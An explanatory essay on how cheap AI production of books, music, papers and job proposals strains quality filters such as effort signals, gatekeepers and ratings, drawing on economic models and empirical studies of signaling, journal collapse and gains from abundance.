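# What happens to quality filters when AI makes creative work cheap and abundant

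## What quality filters are and why cheap production strains them

Artificial intelligence has made books, songs, images and research papers much cheaper to produce since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many more of them now reach the public. Amazon was gaining about 300,000 new e-books a month by late 2025, roughly two and a half times the rate three years earlier, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its notice *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv, a free server where scientists post papers before peer review, received about 42,000 papers in October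 2026.

Nobody can read or hear more than a small fraction of this work, so people depend on quality filters to find the part worth their time. A quality filter is any process that makes better work more likely than worse work to reach an audience. An editor who rejects some good novels and buys some poor ones still acts as a filter, provided that the good novels had a better chance. Filters can also arise without anyone designing or intending them, and some of the most effective have been side effects of how hard it was to make things.

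### Filters before and after publication

Some filters act before the audience sees the work, and the least visible of them is the effort of producing it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so arXiv's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. In October 2026, with that limit gone, arXiv began capping each submitter at two submissions a month. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Her complaint also applies to the effort of production, which always held back work regardless of how much good work there was.

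Visible effort can also be a costly signal, which means an audience can infer something about quality from it because good producers find it easier than bad ones do. A clean, well-organised manuscript of 300 pages used to be such a signal. A skilled writer could finish one in a year or so, while an unskilled writer might never manage it, so an editor could learn something from the first few pages without judging the story. The signal depends on this difference in effort, so if both writers can produce the same pages in an afternoon, the editor can no longer use the pages to tell them apart.

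Another filter is gatekeepers, the people or institutions that decide what to publish, stock or endorse. Richard Caves, an economist at Harvard, devoted a chapter to them in *Creative Industries* (2000), his study of the contracts behind books, records, films and plays. The standard example is a publisher's editor. Booksellers are gatekeepers too, because shelf space is limited and each new title has to displace an old one.

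Other filters select among works that are already available: reviews, ratings, sales rankings, recommendations, and an author's or label's reputation from past work. All of these depend on earlier audiences. A book gets its first rating only after someone has bought it without any ratings to go on, and a new author has no reputation to consult. Gatekeepers can also filter at this stage. Deezer accepts AI-generated tracks into its catalogue, where listeners can find them by searching, but keeps those it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists.

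In book publishing, much of the filtering already happened at these later filters before AI arrived. Amazon opened its Kindle store and its self-publishing service in November 2007. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2026) describe in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* how books then came to market without the traditional gatekeepers. MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research group on the digital economy, reports that self-published books made up about 85% of titles published in the United States in 2025. The labour of writing a book was therefore the only filter left before publication for most new American books.

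### Three meanings of quality

"Better work" can mean at least three things, and studies of AI's effects often slide between them.

Usage, or how much people buy, read, play or rate a work, is the easiest sign of quality to measure. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever induces people to buy books, and their main measure is the number of ratings a book has collected on Amazon. This is a reasonable choice for economists studying how much buyers gain from new books, because it relies on buyers' own decisions. But a book that nobody comes across gets no ratings, however good it is, so usage partly reflects the effects of the filters under study. People can also fake usage. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that they did not reflect real listening.

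Merit is quality as judged by experts such as critics, prize juries, editors and scientific referees. Experts disagree with each other, and their time is expensive, so studies that use merit tend to be small. Fitness for a purpose is narrower and often easier to judge. A stock photograph, a contract template and a sleep playlist don't need to be original, as long as the photograph illustrates the article, the template holds up in court and the playlist lets people sleep.

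A guide to foraging for wild mushrooms may have handsome photographs and lively prose but confuse a poisonous species with an edible one. It may sell thousands of copies and get warm ratings from readers who never went into the woods. Its usage is high, but as a guide it is worse than useless. Any specialist in fungi would say so, but few of its buyers could tell. A filter based on sales and ratings would push the book towards more readers. Whether AI has "lowered quality" can likewise depend, even for the same set of books, on what the speaker means by quality.

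### Why creative work needs filters

Economists call novels and films experience goods because buyers mostly find out what they are worth by consuming them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in marketplace reviews, starts from this difficulty and treats AI-generated text as a further one, because buyers now have to wonder about a book's origin as well as its contents. Samples and blurbs help a little, but a novel's opening pages don't reveal much about its ending, and they are the part that AI systems can most easily make presentable.

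Producers are not much better informed. Nobody knows the demand for a given film, CD or book in advance, which Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* describes as the central uncertainty of the creative industries. Caves named this the "nobody knows" principle, after a remark by the screenwriter William Goldman. The problem is worse because all costs are sunk, meaning that nobody can recover them if the work fails. Caves lists this among the basic traits of these industries in *Contracts Between Art and Commerce* (2003). A studio learns that a film is a flop only after it has paid for the whole film. So gatekeepers cannot be very accurate at picking what will sell. They reject some works that would have succeeded, and nobody ever sees most of those mistakes.

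The remaining reason is limited attention. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained it in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood soon had many rabbits. Many rabbits leave little lettuce, and information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it.

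In the same essay, Simon argued that a new office or computer system relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it gives out. This is a useful test for any filter. An editor who reads a thousand manuscripts and publishes ten passes easily, but a website that adds a long review of every new book may fail.

### How volume strains a filter

A surge in weak submissions can lower the quality of a publisher's list even when its editor is good. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts a year, of which 100 are good, and its editor accepts 80% of the good ones and 5% of the others. The list will have 80 good books and 45 poor ones, so 64% of it will be good. If 2,000 more manuscripts arrive, all of them weak, and the editor accepts them at the same 5% rate, the list will have the same 80 good books but 145 poor ones, and the good share will drop to 36%.

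That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the editor gives every manuscript the same care, when the editor has three times the reading to do in the same working week. Congestion occurs when submissions exceed what reviewers can examine with care. It harms good work directly, because a tired reader who skims will miss more of it. Boboris reports that a single month's submissions to arXiv generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

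But this result assumes that all the extra manuscripts are weak. If one in ten of them were good, as in the original pile, and the publisher found the staff to read them, the share of accepted books that are good would stay at 64%, and the number of good books would rise from 80 to 240. Much of the disagreement about AI and creative work is about how much of the extra work is good and who will review it.

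### Earlier floods

Complaints about too many books are older than printing. Seneca warned in the first century that a multitude of books distracts the reader. In 1545, about a hundred years after Gutenberg began printing, the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a confusing and harmful abundance of books. He did so in the preface to a catalogue meant to cover every known book in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, which was itself a kind of remedy. In the following century, readers could find out from scholarly journals which new books were worth having.

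In a September 2008 talk, transcribed as *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure* (2010), Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet's social effects, argued from this history that printing brought risk along with abundance. A printer had to pay for a whole edition before selling a copy and lost money if the books did not sell, so printers became choosy. Publishers took on the job of choosing because they carried the loss, not because running a press made them good judges of books. Records, films and television also had high starting costs, so they had similar gatekeepers. The internet removed the upfront cost, and with it the economic reason to filter for quality before publishing. Shirky concluded that overload has been normal since the 1500s, and that when people suddenly feel it, they should ask which filter has just broken.

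A publisher that could lose money filters for sales, so it favors merit only to the extent that readers will pay for it. By Caves's principle, the publisher is guessing even about sales.

Shirky's best evidence was his own inbox. One day it seemed to him that the volume of spam had doubled, but when he measured it, he found an increase of only 25%, just enough to defeat his filters. He concluded that volume was not the problem. The example can also support the opposite reading, since a modest rise in volume made the filters fail. A filter that works at one scale may not work at another. The slogan is still useful as practical advice. The volume will not come down again, so the effort should go into the filters, which will need constant adjustment.

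Peter Suber, a campaigner for free access to research, endorsed the thesis within weeks in *Not information overload but filter failure* (Open Access News, 2008). He used it to argue against people who defended prices as a cure for overload. Prices reduce how much people read, but they filter out good work along with bad.

### What is different about AI

The printing press made copying cheap and the internet made distribution cheap, but somebody still had to spend months writing the book. AI greatly shortens the writing itself. Reimers and Waldfogel mention a service that promises a fully formatted book in under 30 minutes, and MIT IDE cites a man with 445 books for sale on Amazon. Simon's point that the recipient bears most of the burden used to need explaining, because authors obviously worked harder than their readers. It is plainly true of a book that takes half an hour to make and several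 hours to read.

The change also makes earlier increases in output an uncertain guide. Reimers and Waldfogel note that when digital technology cut the cost of releasing books and music, the number of new works rose, and their quality, as audiences experienced it, may have risen too. Unlike that technology, AI can directly alter the work itself. It might help poor writers produce something readable or make good writers careless, and it brings in people who would never otherwise have written a book.

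Slop is a disparaging term for low-effort AI output published in bulk. Users of Goodreads, a site for rating books, keep lists of titles they suspect of being slop, and Sasha Rogelberg (2026) applied the word to self-published books on Amazon in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, an article for Fortune. The term does not cover everything made with AI. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% were using AI to assist with their work, and nothing in the survey suggests that all of them were careless.

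There are three competing views of where this leads. The first is that the filters collapse: effort stops distinguishing good work from bad, reviewers fall behind, and human authors suffer dilution. Dilution is a fall in the attention or revenue each work receives because works multiply faster than demand. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it in self-published fiction. The second view, which builds on Caves's principle, is that abundance yields more good work, because where nobody can predict a success, more attempts will produce more successes. The third is that platforms, reputations and evidence of who made a work take over the filtering that editors and high costs used to do.

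## The view that filters collapse

Some argue that AI will make quality filters collapse. In this account, AI removes most of the effort that used to sort good producers from the rest. Editors, referees and readers have no more time for judging than before, so they let more bad work through and their approval becomes a weaker sign of quality. Good producers then have less reason to seek that approval, and as they leave, it becomes an even weaker sign.

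A popular version of this view is *AI content inflation* (2026) by Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter. He argues that platforms reward people for posting more and AI lets them post as much as they want, until nobody wants to hear any of it. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, extends the argument to organisations in general. It lists 50 kinds of submission and request that now take almost no effort to produce, including manuscripts for literary agents, music demos, screenplays, art contest entries, patent applications and insurance claims. The work of preparing them used to keep their numbers down. Narayanan grades the evidence for each case and flags the weak items, but a list of trouble spots is no measure of how often organisations have coped.

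### Why a signal fails when it gets cheap

The claim that effort sorts producers comes from the economist Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he showed how an employer can judge a worker's ability by something that takes effort or money to get, such as a degree, even if the worker learned nothing useful while earning it.

Suppose a polished portfolio earns an illustrator 100 in extra fees because clients take it as evidence of skill. Making one takes time and effort worth 60 to a skilled illustrator and 140 to a less skilled one, so the skilled illustrator gains 40 and the less skilled one would lose 40. Because the reward is between 60 and 140, only skilled illustrators make portfolios, and clients are right to treat them as evidence of skill.

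Suppose AI cuts both costs by 90%, to 6 and 14. At a reward of 100, everyone makes a portfolio. Clients learn nothing from seeing one and stop paying extra for it. Illustrators may have to keep making them, because a missing portfolio would look suspicious. The economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan quotes, makes the same point about tailored cover letters, which became "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

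But a signal can survive a fall in costs. The skilled illustrator's cost in the example is still less than half of the other's, so if clients asked for ten times as much work, the costs would go back to 60 and 140 and the signal would work again. In practice, many signals have a ceiling, since a manuscript with no errors can't be made any cleaner, and clients would also have ten times as much work to look at. The problem is worse if AI closes the gap between the two costs, because if a portfolio costs each illustrator 6, asking for more work won't separate them.

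Strickler has proposed an "Artist's Federal Reserve" that would make artists lose followers automatically each time they post. Artists would again have to give something up to post, so they would post less. By Spence's reasoning, though, this would separate good artists from bad ones only if the good ones lost less by posting or gained more from each post.

Losing a signal also saves money. The skilled illustrators were each spending 60 just to prove their skill. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, David Autor's MIT lecture notes, concludes from Spence that a free market can produce too much information, because what people learn from a signal may be worth less than the senders spend on it.

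### What happened to job proposals

The most direct evidence that AI has weakened a signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on the site from January 2021 to July 2024.

They measured how well each proposal fitted its job by having a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

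Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Proposals were useful to employers only as evidence of a worker's effort, which employers could not observe directly. Workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on a proposal, and those who spent longer wrote better-tailored ones. Among hired workers, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

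In the data from after March 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, but workers tended to have spent less time on the higher-scoring ones. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still see differences between proposals, but the scores no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

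The average job on the site also drew more applications, rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but this was a smaller share of the total.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win by bidding lower. Ratings and other visible facts about workers were a poor substitute for proposals, since they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Yet the total gain to workers and employers fell by just 1%, because workers no longer spent time on proposals and the less able workers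 who replaced the able ones were cheaper.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied how employers on the site behaved after the AI writing tool arrived in April 2023. They used 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, and measured tailoring by how far a letter's keywords overlapped with those of the job post. Workers who had previously written poorly tailored letters gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the differences between workers. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which, so workers who still tailored their own letters lost part of the advantage of doing so.

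Employers turned to work history instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert also found this kind of information to be a weak guide to ability. Even so, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, a result they call preliminary. Their data end five months after the tool's launch.

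These studies are strong evidence that making writing easier can quickly ruin a signal, but weaker evidence about novels or songs. A proposal only signals how good the later work will be, whereas a manuscript is also the product being sold. If AI makes a dull writer's prose clearer, an editor loses a clue about the writer, but readers get a clearer book.

### How approved work gets worse

The next step in the argument is arithmetic and does not depend on signals. The editor in the earlier example accepted 80% of good manuscripts and 5% of weak ones, and 64% of the list was good. If 4,000 weak manuscripts arrive on top of the original 1,000, the list will have the same 80 good books but 245 weak ones, and the good share will drop to about 25%.

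To bring the share of good work on the list back to 64%, the editor would have to accept fewer than 1% of the weak manuscripts without rejecting any more of the good ones. That means being more than five times as strict about weak work with five times as much to read. If the editor rushes and instead accepts 60% of the good manuscripts and 10% of the weak ones, only 11% of the list will be good.

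Good writers lose out even if the editor is as careful as before. The publisher originally accepted 125 books, of which 80 were good. If it still has room for only 125 and picks them at random from the 325 that now pass, about 31 will be good.

Data from scientific journals give some support to the assumption that reviewing capacity stays fixed. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from a major submission system showing that invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. Much of the increase in invitations therefore produced no additional reviews, though the trend began before ChatGPT.

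### Why good producers might leave

A filter gets worse when it passes more bad work, but it collapses only if good producers give up on it. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to describe how this can happen. Sellers know whether their cars are any good and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. The owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. When they withdraw, the average car gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

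The same thing could happen to four illustrators whose work is worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a client. Suppose each will accept no less than 85% of what their work is worth. A client who can't tell them apart offers the average, 70. The best illustrator needs 85 and leaves. The average of the others is 60, but the second-best needs 68 and leaves. The average is then 50, the third needs 51, and only the worst illustrator remains. If the client could see what each illustrator's work was worth, all four could make deals that benefited both sides. This outcome depends on clients being unable to judge quality and good illustrators having better uses for their time, so a few reliable reviews could prevent it.

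Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, apply this reasoning to endorsements. Their main example is a scientific journal, but they mean the model to cover app stores and quality badges on online marketplaces too. They compare a journal, where people judge whether a paper matters, with a platform that only runs automatic checks for correctness. Authors divide their effort between substance (the work that determines what a paper establishes) and presentation (how polished it looks).

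Their first result is about when a journal does any good. Reviewers reward substance, but they may also reward polish. In the simplest version of the model, a journal gets more substantive work out of authors than the platform does if

reviewers' weight on presentation ÷ their weight on substance < κ ÷ ρ

where κ is the cost of presentation and ρ measures how strongly presentation and substance compete for the author's time. Suppose reviewers give polish 40% as much weight as substance. If κ ÷ ρ is 0.5, the journal helps. If AI then cuts the cost of polish by 40%, the threshold falls to 0.3, and the same reviewers, judging exactly as before, draw authors away from substance. When polish was expensive, a soft spot for good writing did little harm because few authors could exploit it.

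The 40% in this example is close to what Bichler and Gopal find in scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The overall rating there rose about 40% as much with presentation as it did with contribution. They warn that this is only a rough guide, since clear writing also helps reviewers see what a paper contributes.

Bichler and Gopal show that reviewers may give polish more weight once everyone has it. If the papers are all genuine, able authors tend to produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a useful clue. In one of their numerical examples, the effort needed for polish falls by a fifth, and the weight that reviewers sensibly put on polish rises from 0.28 to 0.46. The threshold above which that weight discourages substance drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so the journal goes from encouraging substance to discouraging it. They say that such a crossing needs rather special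 conditions, including polish that takes far less effort than substance. If well-polished junk becomes common enough, reviewers do better to count polish against a paper.

If AI makes polishing so automatic that it takes none of the author's time (ρ = 0), polish also stops displacing substance. This seems quite likely for grammar and layout, but less likely where authors spend hours adjusting what the AI has written.

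### The tipping point

Bichler and Gopal's other main result is about credibility, which they define as the share of genuine contributions among the papers a journal endorses. Authors value an endorsement more when it is more credible, and it is more credible when more genuine authors submit. Authors also dislike waiting, and junk submissions make the queue longer.

If no genuine authors submit, everything the journal endorses is junk, so its endorsement is worthless and no genuine author wants to be the first to return. Collapse is therefore always a stable outcome as long as reviewers endorse some junk. Because this is nearly true by definition, the important question is how big a shock it takes to cause a collapse.

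In the worked example, genuine submissions are measured on a scale where 1 means every genuine author submits. With a junk load of 0.1, genuine submissions settle at 0.97, and the journal collapses only if they fall to about 0.01. With a junk load of 0.4, they settle at 0.73, and the threshold for collapse rises to about 0.07. The journal looks a little worse, but the threshold is several times higher. At a junk load of about 0.68, genuine submissions are still around 0.29, but a small further increase in junk sends them to zero. Removing the extra junk afterwards would not bring genuine authors back, because each would still be waiting for the others to submit.

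An editor might not see this coming, because longer queues drive away the less capable genuine authors first, which raises the average ability of those who remain. The journal can seem to be improving while the amount of good work authors produce falls.

The example is harsh because it assumes that reviewers endorse junk as often as genuine papers, whereas the editor in the arithmetic above accepts weak manuscripts at one-sixteenth the rate of good ones. If reviewers never endorse junk, the trap disappears and only the long queues remain. Bichler and Gopal also give a case in which junk rises but levels off below 0.2, and the journal survives indefinitely. They present their results as conditions for collapse and say they are not forecasting it.

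### When readers stop choosing

Readers can also stop looking for good work. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes producers who choose between careful and careless work, and an audience who choose between searching for good items and taking whatever comes. Producers earn the same for each view regardless of quality, so careful work pays only if enough people search for it. People, in turn, benefit from searching only if there is enough careful work to find.

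Suppose there are 20 items and each person has time for 10. Searching helps most when 10 of the items are good. Someone who searches then sees all 10, while someone who doesn't sees 5 on average. If a good item is worth 1 point more than a bad one and the effort of searching takes away 10 points, nobody will search, because searching gains at most 5 points. Producers then have no reason to take care, and the market ends up with careless work and an indifferent audience. If a good item is worth 3 points more and searching takes away 2, searching gains up to 15 points, and a mixture of good and bad work can last. When bad work spreads, more people search, and producers have a reason to take care again.

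In this model, as in the journal model, collapse is always stable once nearly everyone has given up. It is the only possible outcome when searching costs the audience more than they could gain from it. Paying producers more per view does not help in that case, because the audience still has no reason to search.

The formula also implies, contrary to the usual story of the flood, that having more items makes choosiness more valuable, provided that searching doesn't get harder. If there are 1,000 items instead of 20 and people still have time for only 10, the most they can gain by searching rises from 5 good items to 9.9, because picking at random works much less well. But searching probably does get harder, especially if AI makes bad items look like good ones. The model also assumes that people who make the effort to search always recognise good work, which real readers do not.

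### When AI makes signals clearer

All these arguments assume that AI makes good and bad producers look more alike, but it can also make them look more different. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue that the effect depends on whose signals AI improves more. Say an expert's pitch would score 8 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1 and the evaluator finds it harder to tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 5 and telling them apart gets easier.

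In the model, accuracy improves only if AI helps experts substantially more than novices. AI also helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as skill at writing prompts, and this adds noise. If experts and novices gain about equally, the evaluator is worse off.

The researchers tested this with job candidates and entrepreneurs, who wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared these judgements with the writers' actual experience. AI made the pitches better but also more alike, and screening errors rose by 4–9% on average. Employers and investors also wanted 6–9% more of other, costlier information, such as background checks and market research, which suggests that they trusted the pitches less.

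Judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries became more accurate. AI helped the experts among them much more than the non-experts, probably because imperfect English had been hiding what the experts knew, while the non-experts had less knowledge to reveal. Something similar could happen in publishing if AI helps people who have good stories but write clumsy prose.

Whether a loss of 4–9% is large depends on how informative the pitches were to begin with. In the model, the average squared error is proportional to 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the quality of a pitch and the writer's expertise. If r started at 0.6, losing the signal completely would raise the error by 56%, so a 9% rise would be modest. If r started at 0.3, the maximum rise would be only 10%, so a 9% rise would mean that almost all the signal was lost. The experiments also used versions of ChatGPT that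 have since been replaced by much stronger models, which could help novices catch up further or help experts more.

The published version of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes a comparison by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. She had a trained artist produce work with and without the image generator DALL·E, and did the same task herself without any training. About 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both improved with AI, but the artist improved more, because she could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history. The collapse argument depends on the beginner improving more, though a comparison of one artist and one beginner proves little about illustrators in general.

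## The view that more work means more good work

The collapse argument depends on the assumption that most of the work gatekeepers reject is weak, but the economist Joel Waldfogel and several co-authors worry that publishers and record labels reject a good deal of work that audiences would have liked. If Caves's "nobody knows" principle is right, cheap production lets some of that work reach the public, and audiences can then choose which works succeed.

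*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) cites estimates that only about one in ten new films succeeds commercially, with similar figures for books and music. Companies had chosen most of these works and risked their own money on them.

Suppose a label has nine songs to choose from and can afford to release three. The songs would sell 90, 60, 40, 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 thousand copies. A label that could foresee this would release the first three. If costs then fell enough for it to release all nine, listeners would gain only songs less popular than the ones they already had. But a label that has to guess might release the songs that sell 90, 20 and 5. Lower costs would then let it add the songs that sell 60 and 40, two of the best three. Audiences therefore gain more from open entry when gatekeepers are worse at guessing.

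The gain in the foresight case is the ordinary "long tail", the benefit of obscure products that an online shop can stock because it has unlimited shelf space. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the gain in the guessing case the "long tail in production".

### What cheap recording did for music

Aguiar and Waldfogel tested the idea on recorded music. Worldwide revenue had fallen by 70% since 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording, promoting and distributing a song had become much cheaper. They asked what American listeners would have lost in 2011 if two-thirds of that year's new songs, about 90,000, had never come out. Their data covered sales of almost 4 million digital tracks in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries.

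Aguiar and Waldfogel had to decide which two-thirds of the songs would have been missing. They worked out each song's appeal from its sales, then forecast that appeal from which label released the song and from facts a label could have known before release, such as the artist's genre and past sales. The forecast explained about a third of the variation in appeal. In one simulation they removed the songs with the lowest forecasts, as a label with imperfect judgment would have done, and in another they removed the songs that proved least popular, as if the label had perfect foresight.

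The songs with the lowest forecasts were worth $10.09 million to listeners beyond what they paid, compared with $0.51 million for the least popular songs. The long tail in production was therefore nearly 20 times as large as the ordinary one, and still more than 11 times as large when Aguiar and Waldfogel also counted sellers' revenue and the cost of making the songs.

That ratio hardly changes with how readily listeners swap one song for another, but it depends heavily on how accurate the forecast is. With a forecast that explains 43% of the variation in appeal, the ratio drops to about 7.6. Real labels can listen to a song before deciding, and the forecast lacks that information, so the true ratio may be well below 20. Aguiar and Waldfogel partly allow for this by including the label's identity in the forecast, since the major labels tend to sign the more promising artists.

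The $10 million gain is also small in absolute terms. It comes to about three cents a person, and Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music in 2011. A few extra seconds of searching would cancel the gain. Counting the extra songs from every year since 2000 raises the total to about $43 million, or 14 cents a person. The gain is small partly because listeners in the simulations still had more than two million other songs.

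Aguiar and Waldfogel answer the worry about searching by pointing out that new artists and independent labels had taken a growing share of the best-sellers, so listeners were finding the unexpected hits. But AI, unlike digital recording, can also change how good the extra works are.

### Number, average and spread

Reimers and Waldfogel allow for this with a model that describes a year's new works by their number, average quality and spread in quality. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far works typically lie from the average. They assume that quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

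Suppose 1,000 novels come out in a year, with an average quality of 0 and a spread of 1. The tenth-best novel is at the edge of the top 1%, so its quality is 2.33. AI then raises the number of novels to 5,000 and lowers their average quality to −0.2. The tenth-best novel is now at the edge of the top 0.2%, which is 2.88 above the new average, so its quality rises to 2.68 even though the typical novel is worse.

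But if AI also narrows the spread to 0.8, the tenth-best novel scores only 0.8 × 2.88 − 0.2 = 2.10, which is worse than before AI.

| Novels | Average | Spread | 10th best | 100th best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | 1 | 2.68 | 1.85 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.10 | 1.44 |

In the last row, the hundredth-best novel still improves, and the gains start at about 45th place. Someone who reads widely in a genre is better off, but someone who reads only the year's ten best novels is worse off. Bringing the tenth-best novel back to 2.33 would take about 12,600 novels of this kind.

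Even if the spread of quality stays the same, the best works can get worse. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate their model with 200,000 works before AI and a million after, with average quality falling by 0.5. Their figure shows the 200th-best work improving, but with those numbers its quality should fall slightly, from 3.09 to 3.04, and only works ranked below about 700th should improve. Their data on Amazon's e-books look broadly similar to this calculation, with no improvement among the top 200 releases in a category each month.

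There is some evidence that AI narrows the range of quality by lowering the top end. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI sped up the early stages of a picture but sharply reduced how much further effort could improve it. Many of the illustrators responded by stopping sooner and accepting a worse final picture.

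The bell curve may overstate AI's chances of producing a great book. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss whether human writing has a heavy tail, meaning that outstanding books are more common than a bell curve would predict. Their hunch is that AI writing may lack such a tail because language models favour likely words. If so, even a huge number of AI books might not include a great one.

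### Can extra work make readers worse off?

In the table, the 5,000 novels replace the original 1,000. If people keep writing the same novels and AI only adds to them, the tenth-best can't get worse. Suppose 4,000 AI novels with an average of −0.25 and a spread of 0.75 join the original 1,000. The combined set has an average of −0.2 and a spread of 0.81, almost the same as in the last row of the table. But its tenth-best novel scores 2.36, slightly better than before AI, because the best human novels are all still there. The hundredth-best rises to 1.52.

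The standard formula for what a set of works is worth to readers has the same property. In its simplest form, the value is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is the average appeal of each work. Since e^δ is always positive, any new work raises the total, although, as Reimers and Waldfogel note, works of low quality raise it very little. Benzell and Fradkin identify the assumption behind this as free disposal, which means that people can ignore what they don't want at no cost. The formula has no term for the time they spend looking.

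*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which every reader bears a burden that grows with the total amount of AI work. If that burden grows fast enough, making AI production cheaper leaves society worse off, even though prices fall. The readers who care most about quality may stop buying altogether, and their loss is larger than the gain to people who are content with cheap work. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well people can filter out the extra work, since bad novels that never appear in anyone's search results do readers almost no harm.

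Readers could also lose if AI competition led human authors to write less, since the old novels would then no longer all be there.

### Are AI works too much alike?

The argument for abundance also depends on each new work being an independent draw. If 4,000 AI novels are 40 plots with 100 near-copies of each, readers have gained closer to 40 draws. The best of 4,000 independent draws is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 40 is only about 2.2 above it.

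When Reimers and Waldfogel allow for this by treating books as closer substitutes, their estimate of what readers gained from AI books in 2025 falls from 9.8% to 3.2%.

Doshi and Hauser ran the best-known early experiment on whether AI makes creative work more alike, reported in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023) and published in *Science Advances* in 2024. They had 293 people write a short story for young adults and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. According to *what ai does to originality*, a newsletter post, 600 raters scored the stories written with AI ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

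Essays show a similar pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) found that human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. At that rate, 4,000 AI essays would still add variety, about as much as 500 to 2,000 human essays would.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this in several ways and did not find the two clusters. They also objected that the original paper compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any group of writers would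 look alike by that standard, because their metaphors would all be about time. Some sameness remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

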